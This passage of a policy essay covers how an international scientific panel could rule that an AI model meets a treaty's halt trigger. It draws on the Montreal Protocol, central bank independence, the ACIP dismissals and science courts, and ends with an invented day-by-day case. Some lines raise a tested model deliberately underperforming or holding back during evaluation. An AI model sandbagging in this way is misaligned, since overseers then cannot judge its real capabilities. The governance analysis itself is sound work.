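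Governments can vote to speed up the cuts for a chemical already under control. The decision needs a two-thirds majority, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, and it binds everyone. In practice, governments have made these decisions by consensus. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The protocol's default is also unusually strong. If governments ignore a panel's report, the cuts they have already agreed to still take effect. Once a phase-out date arrives, anyone who wants to keep using the chemical must ask for an exemption. For example, the technology panel reviewed such requests for CFCs in asthma inhalers and governments then decided on them, but the ban would have applied if governments had done nothing.

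An AI halt would lack much of what helped the Montreal Protocol. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, but a developer that has to stop training could sell only the models it already has. The nearest equivalent to the protocol's trade measures would be refusing to sell advanced AI chips to countries outside the treaty, which would work only if every country that makes those chips joined.

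Atmospheric scientists also don't need a company's permission to collect air samples. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising again, years after production should have ended worldwide. Other researchers used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. An AI panel has no way to detect a secret training run from across the Pacific.

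### If nobody acts

The table compares the defaults.

| Arrangement | What the experts find | Who decides next | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | National bans meet the treaty's criteria | All parties, by consensus | Trade continues as before |
| Stockholm | A chemical needs global action | The parties, by three-quarters if consensus fails | Use continues |
| EU AI Act | There is reason to suspect that a model poses a risk | The AI Office, within two weeks | The model stays on the market |
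| Montreal, during a phase-out | Faster cuts are needed or possible | The parties, by two-thirds if consensus fails | The agreed cuts continue |
| Montreal, after a phase-out | A use still has no substitute | The parties | The ban applies |

Rotterdam and Stockholm have the same default, so the default cannot explain why Stockholm works better. The number of governments that must agree to depart from the default also matters.

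The parties could write the example clause so that a yes ruling starts a halt unless they overturn it, or so that a halt starts only if they vote for it. Suppose the treaty has three parties, and each independently supports a correct ruling 80% of the time and a mistaken one 40% of the time, and otherwise opposes it. These invented figures illustrate what the default does and doesn't change.

| Rule | Correct ruling leads to a halt | Mistaken ruling leads to a halt | Correct ruling leads to a halt if one government takes no part |
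|---|---|---|---|
| Halt waits for all three to approve | 51% | 6% | 0% |
| Halt waits for two to approve | 90% | 35% | 64% |
| Halt starts unless two overturn it | 90% | 35% | 96% |
| Halt starts unless all three overturn it | 99% | 78% | 100% |

If everybody votes and two votes decide, the default does not affect the outcome. It matters a great deal when one government takes no part, and governments do stay away, as the United States has from recent IPCC sessions. The default also determines whether training continues while a vote is pending, which it does under the first two rules but not under the other two.

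Requiring all three governments to agree to overturn a halt protects best against a missed crossing, but most mistaken halts would then survive because a single rival government could keep one in place. Letting two governments overturn a halt seems better for a small treaty. It prevents the developer's own government from blocking a ruling alone and still gives the parties a realistic way to correct a bad one.

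World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings on trade disputes take effect unless every member agrees to reject them, which the winner will hardly ever do. Before 1995, the losing country could block a ruling against it. The new system worked well for more than twenty years. The United States then refused to let the WTO fill vacancies on its appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A losing country can now block a ruling by appealing to a body that has no members. Governments that cannot block a ruling will look for an earlier step they can block, and appointments are an obvious one.

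An automatic halt might also make the experts even more hesitant than the WHO's advisers were over Covid-19, when a declaration would have bound no one. The panel itself would then fail to declare some of the crossings that the strong default was meant to catch.

Neither version of the clause has any effect until the panel rules, so the parties also need to agree on what happens if it doesn't. The Montreal Protocol's panels have to report on a schedule, but their four-year interval would be far too slow for AI. The parties could instead adopt a compulsory wait like Amodei's after each large training run, but make it last until the panel rules. Vacant seats on the panel would then delay the developer, which would give its government a good reason to fill them.

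## By what right could unelected scientists halt AI training?

A treaty that starts a halt automatically would let a few unelected scientists stop some of the world's most expensive projects by finding that a model "can carry out AI research without human help". Democracies already give unelected people considerable power, such as the power to set interest rates or strike down laws. Political scientists call central banks, courts and similar bodies non-majoritarian institutions, a term that *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* credits to Giandomenico Majone, who first used it for regulatory agencies.

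### Why governments give power away

Competence, the most familiar justification, is a reason to ask scientists for advice, but it doesn't explain why their answer should bind anyone. Few ministers could tell from an evaluator's results whether a model had deliberately underperformed, but they can hire people who can.

A better reason to give scientists this power is their distance from national and commercial interests. A government would be ruling on a company that pays it taxes and perhaps supplies its army, while a panel drawn from several countries has less at stake. The panel would still have a stake in the ruling if its members had ties to AI companies.

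Majone's own argument is about whether governments can make believable promises. In the standard example, a government sincerely promises stable prices, but before an election it gains from cutting interest rates to create a short boom. Workers and firms who expect this raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the boom. Handing interest rates to an independent central bank makes the promise believable. Majone (2000) applied the same reasoning to the European Commission, whose commitments he thought were losing credibility as it became more political. He wanted independent European agencies, working with national regulators, to take over more of its powers. Damonte, summarising Majone's earlier work, notes that such agencies would follow strict mandates.

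People who delegate a job normally choose someone who shares their goals. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, points out that a government trying to make a promise credible must instead choose someone who won't be tempted to break it, because the government expects to be tempted itself. The arrangement also fails if the government can still influence the decision.

A government that signs a halt treaty will face a similar temptation. Before anyone has a model that can do AI research, every party may sincerely want everyone to stop at that point. Once a company in its own country has such a model, a government has much to gain from deciding that restarting a crashed machine counts as human help, so the trigger has not been met. The other parties can foresee this, so a treaty that let each government rule on its own companies would be worth little to them. This seems the best reason to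 have a panel make the ruling.

The comparison with central banks doesn't extend to enforcement. A central bank sets its interest rate itself, while a halt panel can only publish a finding, and a government can let the data centres run anyway. But once the panel had ruled that the trigger was met, that government couldn't claim to be reading the clause differently, and the other parties would know it was breaking the treaty.

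Central banks also win acceptance through results. Central Banking's *Making central banks legitimate* describes the view that unelected bodies earn their powers by performing as intended, but calls this basis "inherently fragile". It would be more fragile for a halt panel, because voters can judge a central bank by monthly inflation figures but would never see the disaster that a correct halt prevented. They would see the cancelled projects and the fall in share prices, so even a panel that was always right might appear to have caused only financial losses.

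### "What makes you boss?"

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund argues that expertise alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do. Inferring that those people may give orders is what he calls the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to the would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

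Estlund put the same question to the economist Bryan Caplan in an online debate about giving economists more political power. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund argued that, whatever he thought himself, some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or graduates decide better, and that this is enough to make it wrong to expect everyone to accept rule by these groups. Caplan answered in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reply than "because there are more of us". He has a point, since majorities can be badly wrong, but his reply persuades only people who already agree about who knows best, and even AI specialists don't agree about that in their own field.

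Estlund leaves room for experts with power, writing in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that his question is a real one and can sometimes have a satisfactory answer. For a halt panel, a fairly good answer is that the governments concerned agreed in advance to accept its rulings. Two companies in a dispute do much the same when they agree on an arbitrator, who need not be the wisest person available.

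Consent covers only what the parties agreed to, however. If they signed a clause about "human help" without defining it, a panel that later decides whether restarting a machine counts as help is making a rule that nobody approved. The consent also comes only from governments that sign the treaty. People in other countries would share the danger of a missed crossing and lose some of the benefits of AI in a false halt, without having been consulted. They aren't consulted now either, since unelected executives at AI companies decide whether a model is too dangerous to develop further.

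*Authority and Expertise* argues that experts have authority if following their directives makes up for the unreliability of those who must obey, without bringing back much the same problem. A government judging its own leading AI company is certainly unreliable. The second condition is harder to satisfy, because the government's bias may also affect whom it appoints to the panel.

Peter raises a more basic doubt in *Political Authority and Expertise*, arguing that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has expertise robust enough to support authority. At present, that is probably true of whether AI development can safely continue, but much less so of whether a model finished a given set of month-long projects unaided. Limiting the clause to narrow questions like the second therefore strengthens the panel's claim to authority as well as improving its accuracy.

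### Values inside the finding

Even a narrow finding involves choices that evidence alone can't settle. For *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff studied the committees that advise American regulators on chemicals and drugs, and found no fixed line between the committees' science and the regulators' policy. Scientists and officials negotiated where to draw it, and calling a question scientific could protect a judgement from challenge. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in *Politics and Expertise* (2021) that values also shape what scientists choose to study and how they frame the results. She thinks committees hide those choices from the public when they present a single agreed view.

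A panel applying the example clause would have to make several such choices before it had a probability to compare with a threshold, including which models to examine first and how much to spend on drawing out their best performance. A panel that tests each model for a week on a small budget will find fewer capable models than one that spends a month and a large computing budget on each. Because the available tests favour work that a computer can mark, the panel's assessment would also be biased towards such work, even if its members were not.

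These arguments make "we only report the science" a weak defence for a panel under attack. The panel's answer still isn't arbitrary, because a model either finishes a project or it doesn't.

### A decision that moves power between states

A halt would also affect the balance of power between countries. If an American company trained the first model that met the clause, a halt on further training would leave that model in American hands and stop Chinese companies from building an equal. If the panel ruled six months later, a Chinese company might have one too. The finding about the American model would be the same in both cases, but its timing would determine whether the halt preserved an American lead or a tie.

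Majone (1998) concedes that giving independent experts important powers raises new problems of democratic legitimacy. He would delegate decisions where everyone can gain from a technically better choice, and have elected majorities make those that mainly redistribute resources. A halt to AI training has features of both kinds. Everyone gains if it prevents a catastrophe, but countries that are behind when it begins may stay behind.

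The parties could settle most of the redistribution when they sign the agreement. For instance, they could decide whether the developer may keep using the model that triggered the halt and whether other parties get access to it. A deadline for each ruling would limit the panel's control over timing. Governments may still refuse to let outsiders make a decision with military consequences, since the United States voted against even a UN panel that only writes reports.

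Of the three jobs, measuring is the easiest to delegate, since regulators already rely on outside laboratories. Governments should give the order to halt, because they can enforce it and have to answer for its effects. A panel's right to make the ruling depends on how far the parties have already settled the value judgments involved. The panel would be making policy if it had to apply an undefined clause with no agreed threshold, but it would be closer to a referee if the parties had fixed the tests, definitions and threshold in advance.

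### How politics reached a vaccine committee

A panel with a sound mandate can still lose its independence through appointments. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US government on vaccines since 1964. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can reject its recommendations, but they matter a great deal in practice because insurers must cover the vaccines ACIP recommends and a federal programme buys vaccines for children from its list.

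On 9 June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). In *HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines*, Kennedy (2025) cited conflicts of interest and a crisis of public trust. But CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* reports that the department did not describe any conflicts among the sitting members. In its announcement, HHS (2025) also said that the Biden administration had appointed all 17, thirteen of them in 2024, so without the dismissals the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

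The complaint about timing is partly justified. Members normally serve for four years, so evenly spaced terms would open about four of the 17 seats a year, and a new administration could choose a majority in a little over two years. Filling thirteen seats in one year gives lasting control to whichever administration is in office. Kennedy's remedy had the same fault, and was worse because he replaced every member at once.

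Kennedy named eight new members two days later, according to the National Press Foundation's *Vaccine Related Activity 2025* (2026). He added more later, some only days before a September meeting, as Scientific American's *Here's What Happened at RFK, Jr.'s Overhauled Vaccine Panel Meeting* reports. The new committee declined to recommend Covid-19 vaccines even for people at high risk, and voted to stop recommending most hepatitis B shots for newborns, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Updated rules for CDC vaccine advisory panel reflect Kennedy skepticism* (2026). In January 2026 the CDC cut the list of routine childhood vaccines without waiting for the committee's recommendation.

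The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 a federal judge largely agreed. American law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in their members' points of view and suited to their task. The judge found that the new committee probably did not meet this standard, and he suspended 13 of its 15 appointments, its votes and the January changes.

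That left too few members to hold a vote. The Justice Department complains in its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that the committee can no longer add, change or withdraw a recommendation for any vaccine. At the appeal hearing on 6 October, one judge said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was justified (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). By then the committee had cancelled two meetings. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

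Kennedy has so far kept his power over the committee despite the case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in April that a new charter broadened the qualifications for members. As of late May, the charter still gave him ultimate authority over membership and did not say how often the committee must meet, according to CIDRAP's *State of U.S. Vaccine Policy* (2026).

The committee fails Gilardi's test because the minister it advises can replace its members. An international halt panel would be somewhat safer, since no single government would appoint all its members. But if three governments each appointed three members and could replace them overnight, each could still swap its independent scientists for delegates. Thatcher (2022) observes in *Reversing delegation* that elected officials have also tried to take formal powers back from independent bodies. Replacing the members instead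 lets officials keep the institution and its reputation.

The case also exposes an awkward feature of American law, which may stop requiring a panel to be balanced once its recommendations become binding. In an earlier dispute over a different health panel, the Supreme Court said that the panel had stopped being an advisory committee once Congress made its recommendations binding. Murphy (2026), the judge in the vaccine case, asked in *Scheduling Order* whether the same reasoning applied to ACIP, which would have exempted it from the balance requirement. The medical groups said it did not, because ACIP's recommendations take effect only after the CDC director adopts them, so their defense of the committee depended on its limited power.

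The Supreme Court let the other health panel keep its binding power largely because the health secretary could dismiss its members at will and block their recommendations. An American panel with the power to halt training might therefore lose the guarantee of balance that advisory committees have and come under closer political control. The parties to a treaty couldn't rely on national law to keep a panel independent, and would have to write the protections into the treaty.

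### Whom do AI experts want to decide?

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists who should set thresholds for AI and who should check whether a system has exceeded them. Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part, though fewer answered each question. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

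| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds them | 1.28 |
| State actors should verify this | 0.89 |
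| AI companies should verify this | 0.79 |

Respondents evidently wanted a broad group to choose the threshold and accredited outsiders to apply it. That fits a treaty in which the parties set the terms and a panel makes the ruling. But the survey did not offer a scientific panel as an option, and "accredited third parties" could mean commercial auditors who only run the tests. Respondents also gave more weight to input from academics (1.43) than from the public (0.66), perhaps because about a quarter of them were academics.

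They were less sure about halts. The statement that capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development averaged only 0.50, and they disagreed about it more than about almost any of the other 97 statements. Support was stronger for the statement that companies should pause development after crossing a "red line", with an average of 1.27. Schuett and colleagues define red lines as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. One of their examples, from a 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists, is close to the example clause. It describes an AI system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

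The survey is two years old and provides little evidence about public opinion. Anyone could respond to an accompanying online consultation, but only 45 people did. Twelve of them stressed expert assessment in setting thresholds and eight stressed public consultation, but the sample is far too small to show what voters would accept.

### What would make the power easier to accept?

The objection about values has the most practical remedy, which is to let elected politicians set the goal and experts apply it. Britain has run monetary policy this way since the late 1990s. The government sets the inflation target, and a nine-member Bank of England committee votes on the interest rate needed to meet it. Under a halt treaty, elected governments could likewise set the decision threshold, and doing so before any case arose would not delay a ruling. The panel would have less freedom, but only over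 the decision that scientists have the weakest claim to make.

Governments could also ask a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen residents who hear from experts and then make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion law between November 2016 and April 2017, and a referendum changed the constitution a year later. Ordinary people could discuss the harm from mistaken halts at least as well as AI researchers could. But assemblies in three countries might choose thresholds of 3%, 10% and 30%, and the treaty needs one number. Diplomats would have to bargain over it, though they would know what their citizens thought.

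Publishing reasons and dissents helps with a different objection, that outsiders can't tell whether a panel has used its power properly. The Bank of England publishes how each member voted. In the vaccine case, the judge suspended the January changes partly because the only reason on record for bypassing the committee was a presidential memorandum. Writing out reasons might take a panel several days, which matters more in a 14-day wait than in a 90-day one. The harm to independence may be a bigger problem than the delay, because members on either side of a decision are easier to pressure when they are named, as IARC's scientists found. A panel could publish numbered opinions without names, although with only nine members, outsiders would probably guess who wrote them.

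Short, renewable halts keep a mistaken panel from stopping an industry indefinitely, but if each lasts three months, testers have to repeat their work four times a year and opponents get four chances to apply pressure. Long, staggered terms for panel members prevent a sudden takeover of the panel, but they leave an incoming government with people its predecessor chose, as HHS complained. Most of those members will also have gained their expertise on much older models.

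Courts can protect a panel from governments, and they can protect companies from the panel. Without court review, a government's discretion may have no limit. When the judge in the vaccine case asked whether courts could review a policy of encouraging people to catch measles, the government's lawyer said they could not. But the courts took nine months after the dismissals to reach a preliminary decision. At the pace METR measured, AI time horizons would grow almost sixfold in that period. The decision also left the committee unable to act. The country still had a vaccine policy because the older schedule stayed in force, but under the example clause, training could continue if the halt panel lacked a quorum. Judges who review a halt panel could be told to rule within weeks, to check procedure and conflicts of interest rather than redo the science, and to replace a disqualified member with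 an alternate.

Some governments will also want a political override, as Britain has for monetary policy. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can instruct the Bank of England on interest rates, but its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government appears to have used the power. A halt treaty could let the parties suspend a ruling on similar terms, with published reasons and an expiry date. This would be riskier than overriding interest rate decisions, because a developer could finish training a successor model in three months. An override that lifts a halt should need more than one government's vote, and the panel's finding should stay on the record while the override lasts.

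## What would a panel designed for this task look like?

In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries proposed exploring an international institution that could convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds (Komaitis, 2026, *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*). A month later, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce AI safety standards, according to Reuters (2026, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*). Before states can meet about a crossed threshold, someone has to establish that it has been crossed. Three detailed designs have features that a panel for this task could use, but only one includes a power to pause AI development.

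### A court for facts

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution to settle disputed scientific facts in time for a political decision. He distrusted advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. His institution would separate scientific questions from moral and political ones, separate judges from advocates, and publish its results. He later added cross-examination. A journalist named the idea the "science court".

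A White House task force that Kantrowitz chaired worked out the details in 1976, as Jurs (2010) recounts in *Science Court*. The court would invite interested groups to propose cases and choose an advocate for each side, much as an agency chooses contractors. Each advocate would list the facts that mattered, and any statement the other side accepted would go straight into the results. The advocates would argue about the rest in public, before judges who were scientists from neighbouring fields. The judges would rule on each disputed statement, or find that nobody knew enough to rule. They would make no recommendations about policy, as Kantrowitz (1977) explained in *Science Court Experiment*.

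Under the example clause, one advocate would argue that a model "can carry out AI research without human help", and the developer would presumably argue that it can't. Judges from neighbouring fields, such as statistics, could follow the evidence and would be less likely to work for the developer's rivals.

About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its best-known critic, left the meeting in favour of trying it. The plan faded after Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, even though Carter had endorsed the principle. The best remaining chance to use a science court was a dispute over a high-voltage power line in Minnesota, where the governor suggested one. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and the line's opponents, but they never agreed on the procedure. Kantrowitz later complained that Washington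 was unwilling to create an institution "that might not be easy to control". Governments negotiating a halt treaty may be unwilling for the same reason.

Small university trials did take place. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who had served on the task force, refereed the opening stages of one about the health effects of power lines in New York State. Scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings but never discussed their disagreements directly. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) describes passing one side's list of claims to the other, which called them vague and untestable. He then passed back a clearer version. In this and similar trials, the two sides disagreed about much less than they had thought. The few remaining disputes could not be settled, usually because nobody had suitable data. Mazur concluded that the court could do without judges and just publish lists of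 agreed and disputed facts.

A halt panel would need judges, because it has to give an answer. But it would often have a better chance of getting the missing data, because testers can usually run an AI model again. Another trial concerned Love Canal, a neighbourhood where chemicals had leaked from a dump, and nobody could go back and measure the residents' exposure.

Mazur also found that the side winning the policy fight was always reluctant to take part. A developer that is free to keep training is on the winning side, so a treaty would have to make participation compulsory.

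### Facts, values and cross-examination

Critics of the science court objected that facts can't be separated from values. Barry Casper argued that choosing which questions to put to the court was already a political judgement. Mazur replied that separating facts from values had been easy in practice, since people could ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal had made residents ill without deciding what to do about it. He is right about Love Canal, but a science court could rule on the example clause only if the parties had already defined "human help".

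Other critics thought adversarial procedure suited science badly, because advocates try to win and the rules are designed more to give a fair hearing than to reach a correct answer. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) supports this objection with four American regulatory disputes. In one, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three scientists sit as judges on the safety of aspartame. They concluded that only further tests could show whether it caused brain tumours. The FDA overruled them and approved the sweetener for some uses.

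The Environmental Protection Agency worked better with its ozone advisers after it dropped an adversarial approach. It had insisted that some questions were policy questions outside the advisers' role. When it let them discuss borderline matters, such as what counts as an "adverse health effect", they came to accept some of its more controversial methods. Jasanoff concludes that negotiation usually works better than confrontation, though she would still keep the scientists institutionally separate from the policymakers.

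She draws on only four cases and judges success largely by whether people accepted the result. That is a reasonable test for a rule on food additives, but a panel could negotiate a widely accepted but wrong answer about an AI model. Her argument is more persuasive for the earlier stage, when the parties write the definitions and choose the tests. Once a case begins, cross-examination seems useful because the developer knows its model best and somebody has to challenge its account.

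### A council that can amend the experts' text

In April 2025, while states were negotiating the UN AI Panel, the political scientists Morse, Trager and Lall proposed a way to give governments influence over its reports without giving each government a veto (*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write an annual report. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would approve the choice of experts and the report.

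The experts' wording would stand unless the council voted by a two-thirds majority to change it. Any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote. The council would try to approve the report by consensus, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority could approve it.

Morse and colleagues reason that governments are more likely to publicise and use a report they have supported, but that the kind of consensus the IPCC requires would take too long for an annual report on AI. Footnotes let a government object without delaying the others, much as a state can join a treaty with a reservation about one paragraph. Under these rules, cutting most of Stavins's text in Berlin would have taken 27 votes, so a handful of governments could not have done it.

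By the same arithmetic, 14 of the 40 states can block approval. They could not rewrite the report, but a credible threat to block it might win them softer wording. If a halt ruling needed the council's approval, the developer's home government would need only 13 allies to block it.

A state can help to block a text by staying away as well as by voting against it, if the two-thirds requirement applies to all members and not just those voting. When the UN voted on the members of its AI Panel in February 2026, only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them. The 117 votes in favour were 97% of the votes cast, including abstentions, but came from only 61% of the UN's 193 member states. The same share of a 40-member council would be about 24 votes, three short of approval.

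The experts could also block their own report, because Morse and colleagues want the committee to adopt it by consensus. Consensus would be easier if the report included every credible position, as they suggest, but that would not help the experts agree on a yes-or-no ruling.

States did not adopt this design. For a halt treaty, the council would be more useful before any case arose. Morse and colleagues suggest that a working group could propose thresholds for evaluating capabilities and risk. A council could approve the thresholds, tests and definitions, and then take no part in individual rulings.

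### Testers who answer to governments

A science court and a council of states would both depend on somebody else to test the model. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that gives this job to national AI safety institutes. The institutes would set a computing threshold and examine every model above it at intervals during development. They would have "grey or white box" access, which lets testers look at some or all of a model's inner workings. The treaty would ideally also cover military models, which the UN AI Panel may not assess.

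The institutes would have to be convinced that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk, so doubt would count against the developer. In their summary, Scholefield and colleagues give the institutes authority to pause development. But under their detailed provisions, the institutes would only determine that a risk was unacceptable, and the states in the treaty would then be responsible for stopping the work.

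The main weakness is that these institutes are part of governments. Each may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, because such tests require deep access and security clearances. The network would then have to accept the American institute's finding about an American model, or refuse to recognise it. Governments would again be judging their own companies, which a panel is supposed to prevent.

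The existing network of institutes is also far from filling this role. It has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union but not China, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Scholefield and colleagues consider both American and Chinese participation necessary for their treaty. The network's members compare methods, and they completed their first guidance on best practice in July 2026.

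Germany's National Security Council also decided in June 2026 to create an institute. Three months later, the government had left much of what would determine the institute's usefulness undecided. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) says that one of the most consequential choices is what happens after the institute's researchers uncover a serious risk. Three rival governments will presumably find that harder to decide together than one government does at home.

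Komaitis would rather build many linked centres of expertise than create a single global overseer. His model is the internet, where separate organisations set technical standards and allocate addresses. This arrangement suits testing, because institutes in different countries can check each other's results. It is less suitable for ruling on a halt, because the parties need one answer that applies to all of them.

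### The example clause, day by day

A treaty could combine parts of these designs. The procedure below illustrates this with invented dates and results for a treaty between the United States, China and Britain. The parties have already approved the tests and set the decision threshold at 10%. They have agreed that restarting a crashed machine does not count as human help but choosing the research question does. A developer may not use a new model to work on its successor until the panel rules.

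The case begins on day 0, when an American developer reports that a newly trained model can complete week-long research projects. The panel's main test uses month-long projects, so the alert comes well before the halt trigger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a significant buffer of this kind between capabilities that developers must report and those that trigger a pause. Month-long projects are about four times as long as week-long ones, so models would need two doublings to reach them, or a little over seven months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. The panel would probably find it easy to rule that the first few models reported don't meet the trigger, and those cases would give it some practice.

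The treaty also requires a report on any training run above a set amount of computation, in case a developer overlooks or hides the capability. This backup is getting less reliable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the computation used in pre-training, the first and once dominant stage of training, has become a poorer proxy for capability. Developers now gain more from reinforcement learning and from giving a model more computing power while it runs. A developer could give an existing model the capability without a large new training run, and if it didn't report this, the panel might never find out.

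During the first week, the panel's secretariat picks nine members from a standing roster, as the WHO does for its emergency committees. Alternates replace anyone with ties to the developer or a close rival. The American and British institutes receive the model without its safeguards, along with logs of how the company uses it. Involving a foreign institute makes a friendly verdict less likely, but the American government could still delay the British institute's security clearances. China would also have to trust two institutes whose governments are allies.

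The institutes test the model from day 8 to day 35. It completes 40 of 50 month-long projects, including six in which somebody restarted a machine. Because people chose those 50 questions, the testers also ask the model to plan ten research programmes of its own. Graders who don't know which plans came from people judge one of the model's ten useful. Four weeks is a short time to judge whether a model could do research indefinitely. The testers have to leave out projects with slow experiments, and the model may be holding back.

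In the following week, the developer and an advocate hired by the panel exchange lists of facts, as in Mazur's trials. They agree about the 50 projects but not about the research plans, because the advocate thinks an awkward format hid the model's ability. The institutes rerun that test in a different format, and the graders now find two of the ten plans useful. This settles one dispute, but the developer still knows far more about the model than the advocate does and can afford to spend more on its case.

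The members give their probabilities in private on day 43, discuss the case, and give them again on day 45. Their final estimates are 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 25 and 30%. The average is 14% and the median is 12%, both above the threshold. The members all relied on the same tests, so their errors may well be correlated. Two members could also have changed the outcome. If the two highest estimates had each been 5%, the average would have been 9% and the panel would have cleared the model.

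The panel therefore issues a provisional yes on day 45, and the governments order a three-month halt at once. The developer and the parties have until day 60 to point out mistakes, after which the panel confirms the ruling or withdraws it. The provisional stage allows a quick halt and leaves time to review the ruling. But members who have stopped a very expensive project may be reluctant to admit an error two weeks later, and withdrawing the ruling would not undo the fall in the developer's share price.

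On day 60 the panel confirms the ruling. It publishes the test results and all nine estimates without names, and the three members who put the probability below 10% explain why. The panel leaves out details that would help other developers build a similar model, so outside scientists have to trust it on part of the ruling.

If the panel had not ruled by day 45, the ban on using the model to build its successor would have continued until it did. This default removes the developer's reason to stall, but it gives a rival government a reason to do so, since that government could hold the American company back by refusing to agree on new members for the roster. The yes ruling stands unless two of the three governments vote to overturn it. Even so, if Washington came to suspect that a Chinese developer was hiding a similar model, it could let the American company resume training, and the panel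 could only report the breach.
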